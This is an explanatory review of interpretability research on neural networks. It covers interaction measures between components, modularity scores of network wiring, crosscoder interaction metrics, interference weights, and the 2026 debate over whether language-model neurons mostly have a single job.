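The neuron carries information about both inputs in each case, and the formula detects only whether it combines them, so zero interaction does not mean that a component represents one feature. If A is French text and B is computer code, the neuron with a bias of 0 responds to each separately and is plainly polysemantic, yet its interaction is zero. The neuron with a bias of −1 is active only when French and code occur together. It arguably represents one feature, code with French comments, but its interaction is 1.

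The result also depends on which output researchers choose, because two components can interact on one scale but not on another. Suppose a model is choosing between two words, and A and B each add 2 to the score (logit) in favour of one of them. If the score is 0 with neither component, it is 2 with only one and 4 with both, so the interaction is 0. But the probability of that word is 0.50 with neither component, 0.88 with only one and 0.98 with both, so the interaction is −0.28.

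### More than two components

With more than two components, the interaction between any pair can depend on which others are present. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(a + b + c − 2), again with inputs of 1, the interaction between A and B is 0 when C is absent and 1 when C is present.

The Shapley–Taylor index, proposed by Dhamdhere and colleagues, averages over these possibilities. For each possible order of the components, it calculates the interaction of A and B when only the components that come before both are present, then averages the results. C comes before both A and B in a third of the orders, so the index for A and B is 1/3. The other two pairs also get 1/3, and the three values add up to 1, which is the neuron's activation when all the inputs are present.

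The individual effects and the pair indices always add up to the total change, but to achieve this, the index has to divide any interaction among three or more components between pairs. It does this even when, as in the example, no pair can activate the neuron without the third input. An exact calculation also takes a lot of compute, because the number of possible backgrounds doubles with each extra component. With 20 components, each pair has 262,144 backgrounds, so researchers usually use a sample of them.

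In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) applied a less compute-intensive method to Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents of a sparse autoencoder, removed 384 random subsets of them, and recorded how each removal changed a behaviour such as subject–verb agreement. They fitted an additive model, in which each latent has a fixed effect, to 256 of the subsets and tested it on the other 128. Their residual is the share of the variation that the additive model fails to predict. For the two-input neuron above, if all four input combinations were equally common, the residual would be 0 with a bias of 0 and 1/3 with a bias of −1.

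The typical residual was above zero in every setting Ma and colleagues tried, but it was often small. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral it was 0.02, compared with 0.12 when they replaced the latents with random rotations, which span the same subspace and have the same sum. The latents had a lower residual than the rotations in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, which is evidence that the latents are better than arbitrary axes. But the comparison may overstate the latents' advantage. A rotated component mixes several latents, so removing it can leave a latent at a negative strength or above its usual strength, and these unusual states could themselves cause interactions.

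A low residual can also depend little on which components are chosen. Residuals usually fell in later layers, and they also fell for the random rotations. This is partly because less computation remains after a late layer, which gives components fewer opportunities to interact, whatever they represent.

Effects were much less additive when Ma and colleagues added steering vectors instead of removing latents. They combined 16 published steering vectors in Llama and measured the effect on 1,400 exam questions. The additive model left 64% of the variation unexplained, and a model with a term for every pair still left 39%. The size of the changes may be one reason. In the earlier experiment, effects became more additive in eight of nine settings when they removed only half of each latent's contribution. Most curves are nearly straight over a short distance, so components that seem independent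 under a mild intervention may interact under a strong one.

### The network as a graph

Researchers can also look for separate components in a network's weights, without running the network. They treat the network as a graph in which each neuron is a node. The strength of the connection between two neurons in adjacent layers is the absolute value of the weight between them. A module is then a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest.

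Two scores are common. Modularity, or Q, is the share of the total connection strength that lies inside groups, minus the share that chance would put there if each neuron kept its total strength but connected at random. The normalised cut, or n-cut, takes the connection strength that leaves each group, divides it by the total strength of the group's neurons, and adds up the results:

n-cut = Σ (strength leaving group) / (total strength of the group's neurons)

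A modular network has a high Q and a low n-cut. Suppose neurons 1 and 3 are in one layer and neurons 2 and 4 are in the next. Connections 1–2 and 3–4 each have a strength of 4, and connections 1–4 and 3–2 each have a strength of 1. If the groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, then 8 of the 10 units of strength lie inside groups. We would expect half to lie there by chance, so Q is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The maximum Q for two equal groups is 0.5. The connections leaving each group have a total strength of 2, and the connection strengths of its two neurons add up to 5 + 5 = 10, so the n-cut is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

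In a large network there are far too many possible groupings to try them all. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, use spectral clustering to find a good one:

1. Put the connection strengths in a matrix A, and each neuron's total strength on the diagonal of a matrix D.
2. Find the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues, where k is the number of groups. Each eigenvector has one entry for every neuron, and strongly connected neurons tend to have similar entries.
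3. Use each neuron's k entries as its coordinates.
4. Group neurons whose coordinates are close together.

The graph can also be built from something other than the weights. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) calculates Q once from a network's weights and once from the correlations between its neurons' activations, to distinguish structural from functional organisation. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared several measures of how closely two neurons are related. One uses the second derivative of the loss with respect to both neurons' activations, which is the interaction formula applied to very small changes.

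Lange and colleagues grouped neurons in simple image classifiers using two kinds of measures, some based on how neurons respond to inputs and others based on how they affect the output. Measures of the same kind usually produced similar groups, but the groups from the input measures had little in common with those from the output measures, so the modules found in a network can depend on which kind is used.

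### Trained networks and shuffled ones

A clustering program will find groups in almost any graph, so a clustering score means little without a comparison. To get one, Filan and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network and clustered the result. Shuffling keeps the same weights but removes any organisation that training gave them.

An earlier paper that this work replaced, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), reports the first results. The networks were small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. After training, the researchers pruned them, removing the smallest weights until 90% were gone, and divided each network into four groups. They trained some of the networks with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. These are the average n-cuts, with ten networks in each row:

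| Dataset | Dropout | Trained | Shuffled | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 |
| MNIST (digits) | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 |

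Most of the trained networks were more modular than chance, but not by much. With four groups, the n-cut would be 0 if no connections crossed between groups and 4 if all did. Even at the best average, 1.73, about 43% of a typical group's connection strength led outside it. The paper calls the networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Much of the apparent modularity also came from pruning. Untrained networks with random weights had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45. The shuffled networks, which were pruned but had no other organisation, scored about 2.0, because a sparse random graph can usually be divided into groups with relatively few connections between them. Without dropout, training lowered the n-cut by at most about another 0.1.

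The remaining modularity does seem to depend on learning. Networks trained on random images with random labels learned nothing and ended up about as modular as their shuffled versions. When the set of images was small enough to memorise, each of the ten networks that memorised it was more modular than all of its shuffled versions.

Filan and colleagues later found the same pattern in much larger image classifiers, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which were more modular than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. They also tested whether modules form when a task has separable parts. They trained some networks to output the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side. Other networks saw two examples of the same digit and only had to name it. The networks trained on sums were more modular than the others relative to their shuffled versions, but their absolute n-cuts were no better.

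An obvious weakness of these scores is that they ignore what the network computes. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the graph but leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. A densely wired group may also have no distinct function. When Hod and colleagues ablated such clusters, they found little sign that any of them specialized in particular image classes.

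Training can make wiring more modular. Filan and colleagues added a penalty on the eigenvalues that spectral clustering uses, and their networks became more modular with little loss of accuracy. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that networks trained with a penalty inspired by noise in neurons developed modular wiring on modular tasks. But neither result establishes that more modular wiring gives the modules separate functions.

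### Modular wiring without separate jobs

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) tested this directly by building networks with controllable structural modularity. Each network had two halves of 100 neurons, and each half received an image of a different digit. The task was to name one digit or the other, depending on whether the two digits were both odd, both even, or one of each. Each half could recognise its own digit and needed to learn from the other half only whether the other digit was odd or even.

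Connections within each half were dense, and a share p of the possible connections between the halves was present. With equal halves, Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)). It ranges from 0 when every connection is present to almost 0.5 when hardly any are:

| Share of possible connections (p) | Connections in each direction | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 |
| 18% | about 1,800 | 0.35 |
| 11% | 1,100 | 0.40 |
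| 1% | 100 | 0.49 |
| 0.01% | 1 | just under 0.50 |

Functional modularity was harder to define, so Béna and Goodman used three measures:

- They passed each half's output through a bottleneck of five neurons, then retrained only the final readout to name one digit. A specialised half should let the readout name its own digit but not the other half's.
- They searched for the 5% of the network's weights that could best name one digit, and counted how many of them lay in each half.
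- They kept one digit the same, varied the other, and measured how similar a half's activity remained.

Each measure is converted into a specialisation score, (own − other) / (own + other). The score is 1 when a half deals only with its own digit and 0 when the half deals with both digits equally. For example, a readout from one half that identified that half's digit 90% of the time and the other half's digit 30% of the time would give a score of 0.6/1.2, or 0.5.

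All three measures rose as the connections between the halves became sparser, but mostly when the connections were already very sparse. The bottleneck and similarity measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, and the weight measure did not increase substantially until about 0.4. The halves could have almost no specialisation at a Q of 0.35, even though that value looks strongly modular on a scale that ends at 0.5.

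The scale of Q is part of the explanation. Going from 100 connections to 1 changes Q by less than 0.01, but 100 connections can carry far more than the single bit the task requires, and nothing in training stopped the halves from sharing more than that bit. The result is more convincing because the measures agree, although the bottleneck and similarity measures show only what information a half contains, and the network may not use that information.

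In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), Béna and Goodman repeated the experiment with halves of 25 neurons and replaced the weight measure with an ablation test. Specialisation was still weak at Q values above 0.4. It depended mainly on the number of connections between the halves when each half received only its own digit, and mainly on the size of the halves when both received both digits. In the second case, the halves specialised once one of them had too few neurons to recognise both digits. Specialisation also weakened when the two digits were correlated, because one digit then helped to predict the other.

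These are toy networks with a boundary that the researchers chose in advance, so the threshold of 0.49 may not apply to other networks. But they do show that a high Q does not guarantee that components have separate jobs.

### Interactions between crosscoder latents

Neurons might be the wrong nodes. If a network stores features as directions that involve many neurons, a graph of neurons could look densely connected even when the features interact very little. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) describes an attempt to find axes with sparser and more modular interactions between adjacent layers. The attempt succeeded on two toy models, but in small language models the interactions remained relatively dense and the new components were no easier to interpret.

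More recent work uses crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced as a variant of the sparse autoencoder. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of many layers, instead of one, from a single set of latents:

u = σ(Σ Wₑˡ aˡ + b), and then aˡ ≈ W_dˡ u for every layer l

Here aˡ is the activation vector at layer l, Wₑˡ and W_dˡ are that layer's encoding and decoding matrices, and σ keeps only the strongest latents. Each latent has one activation per token, shared across layers, but a different direction in each layer.

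*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a measure of interaction from an attempt to prove that a model performs well. Running a model on every example would prove this, but only at great cost. The idea behind compact proofs is that someone who understands the model should be able to find a shorter proof. The argument is roughly as follows:

1. The error in the model's final activations is at most their distance from the crosscoder's reconstruction, plus the distance from that reconstruction to the correct answer. The second distance is easy to calculate.
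2. To limit the first distance, work through the layers in order. The reconstruction error after a layer is at most K times the error before it, plus whatever new error the layer introduces. K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference.
3. To limit the new error cheaply, approximate the layer by a sum of functions that each depend on one latent. Any difference between the layer and this sum comes from latents acting together.
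4. In an MLP, keep only the latent that contributes most to each neuron on each input, called the dominant latent. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so ignoring the other latents causes an error no larger than their total contribution.

The interaction metric is the part of this error that a single non-dominant latent can cause. If i is the dominant latent at neuron k and j is another latent,

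I(i, j) = |wₖ| × |uⱼ (vₖ · dⱼ)| / N

Here uⱼ is the activation of latent j, dⱼ is its direction, vₖ is the weight vector neuron k uses to read from the residual stream, |wₖ| is the length of the neuron's output vector, and N is a typical size for the residual stream. Suppose three latents contribute 3, 1 and −0.5 to a neuron's input, the output vector has length 2, and N is 10. The first latent is dominant, with 3/4.5 or 67% of the total absolute contribution, and its interactions with the others are 0.2 and 0.1.

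The crosscoder metric measures how much a neuron's input depends on more than one latent, which is different from the interaction defined earlier. In the neuron with a bias of 0, the two inputs add up, so their interaction is 0. The crosscoder metric would still be above 0, because ignoring either input would cause an error. This makes it closer to what a test for monosemanticity should measure.

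A neuron can pass this test and still be polysemantic, because the dominant latent can differ from one input to the next. For example, a neuron that responds only to a Korean latent on one text and only to a citation latent on another would have a metric of 0 on both.

The researchers also used the metric in training by penalizing the contributions of non-dominant latents. Their main model was TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model that writes simple children's stories, and their crosscoder had 1,536 latents. Without the penalty, the dominant latent supplied an average of 30% of the total contribution to a neuron's input. The penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. A stronger penalty raised it to 92% but increased reconstruction error by about 25%.

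To check that the dominant latents accounted for more of the model's performance, they removed every other latent's contribution at each neuron and measured how much performance remained. In the second layer, a crosscoder with a moderate penalty kept 63% of the loss that its full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for the ordinary crosscoder. This is good evidence that the penalty made single latents more sufficient, since the test measures the effect on the model's predictions as well as the sizes of the contributions. But these percentages are relative to what the full reconstruction recovers, and that fraction fell from over 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, so keeping a large share in the last layer would mean little.

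The researchers then compared their metric with Shapley–Taylor indices, treating each neuron's activation as a function of the active latents. Removing latents according to either measure gave similar results, and the penalty shifted the indices from pairs to individual latents. This supports using the metric as a substitute for a standard measure. The computation needed for the metric grows in proportion to the number of latents, while the computation needed for exact Shapley–Taylor indices grows exponentially. To make the comparison possible, the researchers had to write their own sampling program, which was more than 100 times as fast as the usual one.

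The penalty did not seem to make latents harder to interpret. Descriptions written by a language model predicted which tokens activated the latents about equally well with and without the penalty. The metric also produced sensible groups. When the researchers sorted the latents into 73 clusters, a language model picked the missing member of a cluster from five descriptions 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

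The main uncertainty is whether these results hold in larger models. The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction error looked similar in other small models from the TinyStories and Pythia families. But TinyStories-33M has neurons that are unusually easy to interpret, and the metric covers only MLPs, leaving out attention and the rescaling between layers. The proof does not yet work for a whole model, because the errors accumulate and make the bound too loose to be informative.

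### Large weights that are not useful

Measures based on wiring treat strong connections as important. Under superposition they may not be, because components with overlapping directions are connected whether or not this helps the model. In the earlier example of three features spaced 120 degrees apart, a component that writes the French feature to the residual stream also sends a signal of −½ to any component that reads the code feature. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such connections interference weights.

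Olah and colleagues studied small artificial networks that represent many features in a few dimensions. In their more realistic examples, they could not remove the interference by ignoring small weights, because real and interference weights overlapped in size. One way to distinguish the two was to train the network twice from different starting points, because the real weights were similar in both versions and the interference weights were unrelated.

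In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic then looked for interference weights in a trained one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from its input. They multiplied the model's matrices together to calculate virtual weights, which are the direct connections between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. There were about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of original parameters.

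Each virtual weight received two scores. Its effectiveness is how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities. Its helpfulness is how much removing it would raise the loss, so a weight with negative helpfulness makes the predictions worse. Effectiveness is easier to estimate, but only helpfulness shows whether a weight improves the predictions.

In one example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN" to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It usually has little effect because other paths outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped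 out of the top group and "E" rose to second place.

Some large weights are useful, while others are misleading. A latent for Chinese text has its largest weights to a Chinese full stop and to fragments of Chinese characters, and these weights are useful. But a latent that responds mainly to the ends of French words has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective or harmful.

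Two large weights can also cancel out. One latent in the model is active on line breaks in computer code, yet its strongest positive inputs appear to come from a token's position in the text. Position also reaches this latent through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the sum of the two effects is nearly constant. Someone who read only the direct weights would wrongly conclude that the latent tracks position.

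Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. A graph of all virtual weights would therefore contain many connections that hardly affect the model, and could make the model look less modular than it is. Ranking weights by size was a much worse way to identify those that could be removed.

The 15% of weights left after this filtering still number about 50 million, 17 times the number of original parameters. In a random sample of virtual weights, nearly half had a positive average helpfulness, although many of these effects were tiny. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping about 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still around 8 million connections for a one-layer model. They suspect that the remaining density comes mostly from their choice of components, and that the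 same model might need far fewer connections if the components were, for example, whole languages or parts of speech instead of individual tokens.

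## Do individual neurons in language models mostly have one job?

Turner and colleagues suspected that their one-layer model looked densely connected mainly because of the components they had chosen. In October and November 2026, researchers at Anthropic and at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that a model's own neurons are much better components than most people in the field had assumed. If so, researchers could study a model directly instead of first training an autoencoder to split it into components.

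The older belief rested partly on ratings from 2023. Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in a small one-layer model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata started that OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire. In his October essay, he argues that he and others misread the evidence for the older belief. One researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article on the debate. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

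### The cat-and-car neuron

One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation that cats and cars share no underlying feature and that the neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it".

*Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars. The neuron would then have one feature, which researchers mistook for two because they were thinking in terms of objects. This is plausible, but almost any two objects share some shape. The explanation would be much stronger if V shapes on other things, such as shirt collars, also activated the neuron, and if cats and cars with the V covered did not. It would also have to account for the cat legs.

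In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a second piece of evidence, this time for superposition, in a circuit in the same network. A feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons that otherwise detected dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

Such a scheme could work. Suppose a car adds 0.3 to each of ten dog neurons, while a dog activates only two of them, at 1 each. A later neuron that adds up all ten gets 3 for a car and 2 for a dog, so with a threshold of 2.5 it would detect only the car. But Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses this combined signal, which means the dog neurons aren't storing information about the car for later use. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This leaves the original argument without its main example, but it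 doesn't show that superposition is rare, since few people may have looked for such circuits.

### How a neuron might acquire several jobs

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing begins to detect something closely related, and then something related to that. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then began to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only that the neuron responds to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

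If superposition is the explanation instead, features share a neuron only because they seldom interfere, so any unrelated feature will do, and knowing one of the neuron's jobs gives no clue to the others. Researchers can compare the two explanations by saving copies of a model throughout training and checking whether each new kind of input a neuron responds to resembles the earlier ones. Cammarata says that it does everywhere he has looked, including in the least legible neurons he could find in a retrained InceptionV1. But a person who knows both ends of a chain can usually think of a link between them. A fairer test would mix real chains with chains assembled from different neurons and ask raters to tell them apart.

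His experiments on network size depend less on this kind of judgement. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep networks learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret.

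He then trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. If polysemanticity came from a shortage of neurons, the smallest networks should have mixed unrelated features the most. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had one for each kind. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't force an image classifier to combine unrelated features. It is weaker evidence about language models, which handle far more varied material than labelled photographs.

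### The 90% estimate

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In these audits, about 90% of poles had a single main job, although many also had minor related offshoots. About another 7% had two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

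A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so the share of whole neurons with one job must be lower than the share of poles with one job. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles will have one job in only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9). Even these neurons may have a different job at each pole. The OLMo neuron that promotes "again" with one sign and suppresses it with the other could count as having one job at each pole, but it is not obvious that the whole neuron has a single job.

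Cammarata acknowledges how much the figure depends on thresholds. One neuron in his audits responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether the weaker responses count depends on how the threshold is set. Suppose a neuron's strongest activation in 100,000 tokens is 10, and only 100 tokens activate it at 5 or above. Keeping activations of at least half the maximum selects those 100 tokens, while keeping the top 1% selects 1,000, including 900 weaker ones that may make the same neuron appear to have more jobs.

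Errors in the auditing software can also skew the estimate. The software listed unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. When the team examined such "unrelated jobs" closely, they almost always found an explanation of this kind. But if they gave less scrutiny to the neurons that had already passed, they would have caught more neurons wrongly failed than wrongly passed, and their estimate of how many neurons have one job would be too high.

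Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, using small samples and considering only strong activations. Not being an arbitrary mixture is an easier standard, because a neuron with three related jobs meets it. Similarly, the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much cleaner models have become since 2023, because the models, the tools, the unit and the definition of success all changed.

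### Grouping activations by their causes and effects

The companion paper by Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues, published on 10 November, avoids some of these problems by defining a neuron's job in terms of computation. For each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the researchers trace which earlier neurons drive its activation and how later neurons use its output, which together make up a subcircuit. They then cluster the subcircuits, grouping occasions when the neuron interacts with the same neurons in the same way. They call each group a mode.

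This can separate activations that look similar and group together ones that look different. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. If the neuron had responded to mountains, ski resorts and Denver through the same connections, those would all have counted as one mode, even if the texts varied.

Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons have either one mode or one that is "overwhelmingly causally significant". A neuron in the second group might have one mode that accounts for 98% of its effect and another that accounts for 2%. Whether it has one job or two depends on whether modes are weighted by their effect or simply counted. Someone who wants a rough map of the model can ignore the small mode, but someone who wants to delete the neuron, or is looking for a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, can't ignore it.

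The number of modes also depends on how finely the program divides the subcircuits. A coarse setting would give nearly every neuron one mode. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as baselines, which are the right comparison for this problem. A random direction mixes many neurons, so its activations should be harder to sort into a few groups. The small number of modes is evidence about neurons only to the extent that random directions have more.

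The researchers then used AI agents to write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is fairly easy, because the description "place names in the American West" would distinguish a passage about Colorado from most random passages even if the neuron wasn't active for Utah or Wyoming.

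The judge's accuracy would also be less useful in practice than it seems. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron is active. Out of 1,000 passages, the judge would probably flag the one where the neuron is active, but it would also flag about 50 others by mistake. The neuron would be active in only about 2% of the flagged passages.

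Simulation is a harder test. Here a model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers insert the predicted values in place of the real ones. Their score is

(damage from ablation − damage with simulated activations) / (most damage that could be restored)

When the neurons were strongly active, the simulations scored 73%. For example, if ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.10, and at most 0.08 of that increase could be undone, a score of 73% would mean that the simulation undid about 0.058. This is better evidence than detection, because a description too vague to predict the neuron's activation on each token would undo little of the increase.

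A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues thus showed that the descriptions identify something sufficient to activate the neuron, beyond the examples already seen. But a neuron with two jobs could also pass this test if the description covered only one of them.

### What a neuron adds on a single input

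In work from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute to a model's output. They interpreted each neuron's output vector w using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which finds a direction in the model's activations for each token in its vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "John" makes the model more likely to say "John". If w lies close to the directions for "John" and "Johnny" and far from those for other tokens, the neuron's contribution has an obvious meaning.

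The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has only negative activations when its gate is open, so it adds −w. Interpreting w without accounting for the sign would reverse the neuron's meaning. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They measured what a neuron adds on one occasion. Polysemanticity usually refers to everything a neuron does across all inputs, so the result doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one job.

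The "John" neuron counts as adding one concept every time, even though it covers two unrelated subjects across the whole dataset, the password-cracking program and the Gospel writer. A neuron could even clearly have two jobs without ever adding two concepts at once. For example, its positive activations could occur in French text and promote French articles, while its negative activations occur in recipes and promote names of kitchen equipment.

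The 1% is also a share of cases, not of neurons, so it could come from one neuron in a hundred adding two concepts every time, or from every neuron doing so one time in a hundred. Because the J-lens expresses everything in tokens, it may miss contributions that no word captures, such as a signal about sentence structure.

Still, the result removes one difficulty in interpreting neurons. If neurons often added several unrelated concepts together, researchers would have to work out which part of each contribution the model was using. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This answers the objection that each layer represents concepts in its own way, which would force researchers to start again at every layer.

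Shone and Dunlap also tried steering a model's behaviour with neurons, which an AI agent or a simple search chose by their most activating passages, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings. They report that adding the chosen neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. They also used neurons to show how most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, hid the knowledge instead of removing it. These results are useful whether or not each neuron has one job. A vector can have a reliable effect at one strength and a different effect at another, as Hewitt's steering vectors did.

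### Superposition outside the neurons

Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a model can use superposition even if its neurons each have one job, although many people took polysemantic neurons as a sign of superposition. She thinks a typical well-trained transformer compresses features in the residual stream, where they share overlapping directions, but not in its MLP neurons. She limits this claim to models at or near full capacity, because a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features.

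One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP layers do. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Each layer's MLP has more room, with 14,336 neurons, and only has to hold the results of its own step.

Another reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. If 100 other features are present at a strength of 1, their overlaps add noise of about √100/64, or 0.16, to the reading of any one feature. A neuron devoted to that feature can filter out the noise by activating only above 0.5. But if each neuron carried parts of many features, it could not filter any of them separately, and the noise would pass to the next layer. A model could perhaps correct such errors with additional computation, but Linsefors thinks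 this is probably not worthwhile.

She also points to VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's parameters into subcomponents. It found fewer active subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons, so the MLPs did not have more features to represent than neurons. This is weaker support than it looks, because neurons can be polysemantic even without extra features. In the earlier example with French and code, both neurons are polysemantic even though there are only two features. The method may also have missed some subcomponents.

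If Linsefors is right, the interference weights that Olah and colleagues described are not evidence against neurons having one job, since they arise from crowding in the residual stream. A model whose neurons each have one job could also store more facts than it has neurons. One neuron might promote everything connected with Texas and another might promote all state capitals, so only "Austin" would get support from both. In this way, 50 neurons for states and 10 for kinds of fact could cover 500 facts. Consistent with this, Shone and Dunlap found that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represented concepts related to it.

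### What counts as one job

Part of the disagreement comes from the fact that the researchers are counting different things:

| Source | What they count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Jobs of each pole, mainly when strongly active | About 90% have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | Groups of similar subcircuits for each neuron | Most have one, or one that dominates |
| Shone and Dunlap | Unrelated concepts added on one occasion | Two in about 1% or fewer of cases |

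The "John" neuron has two jobs if we count the subjects that activate it and one if we count what it adds. Counting subcircuits could give either answer, because different earlier neurons presumably recognise software and scripture, while later neurons may use the word "John" the same way in both cases. No experiment can decide which count is correct in general, because the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone using the neuron as a detector cares about its inputs, while someone trying to edit the output cares about what it adds.

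Cammarata doubts that the exact count matters much and thinks it's more important why things share a neuron. That's reasonable, but his view then depends mostly on what counts as "related". His 90% includes neurons with related offshoots, and people differ about how distant a relation can be.

A labelling study could settle whether the 90% estimate holds under a stated definition. Raters would need to fix the granularity and activation threshold in advance, then judge a random sample of poles without knowing where each came from. The sample should include fake neurons, made by combining the top texts of two real ones chosen at random. The estimate would be hard to dispute if raters passed about 90% of the real poles while rejecting nearly all the fakes. A 90% pass rate for real neurons would be little evidence if raters also accepted most of the fakes as having one job with offshoots. The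 group that ran the 23-model replication described below plans a labelling study of this claim.

### Whether weak activations matter

Most of the evidence that neurons have one job comes from strong activations. Tigges and colleagues defend this focus by showing that the model depends little on weaker activations. On each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. They also report that neurons have most of their influence when activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, the ranges they can describe most precisely.

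The 2.9% increase in loss seems small in terms of token probabilities, but it could be equivalent to a large cut in training compute. If the loss were 2, it would rise to 2.058, and the probability that the model gives to the correct token would fall by about 6% on average. If doubling a model's training compute lowered its loss by 3%, removing the weak activations would raise the loss about as much as halving the compute.

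A small average rise in loss could also come from severe damage to a few tokens. If the whole rise of 0.058 fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would increase by 5.8, and the model would give the correct answer about 1/330 of its former probability. Tigges and colleagues go beyond the average in one respect, by examining how "double-negative" activations restore reasoning. These are presumably activations for which the gate value and the "in" value are both negative. They are usually small, so some activations that a ranking by strength would discard seem to matter for reasoning.

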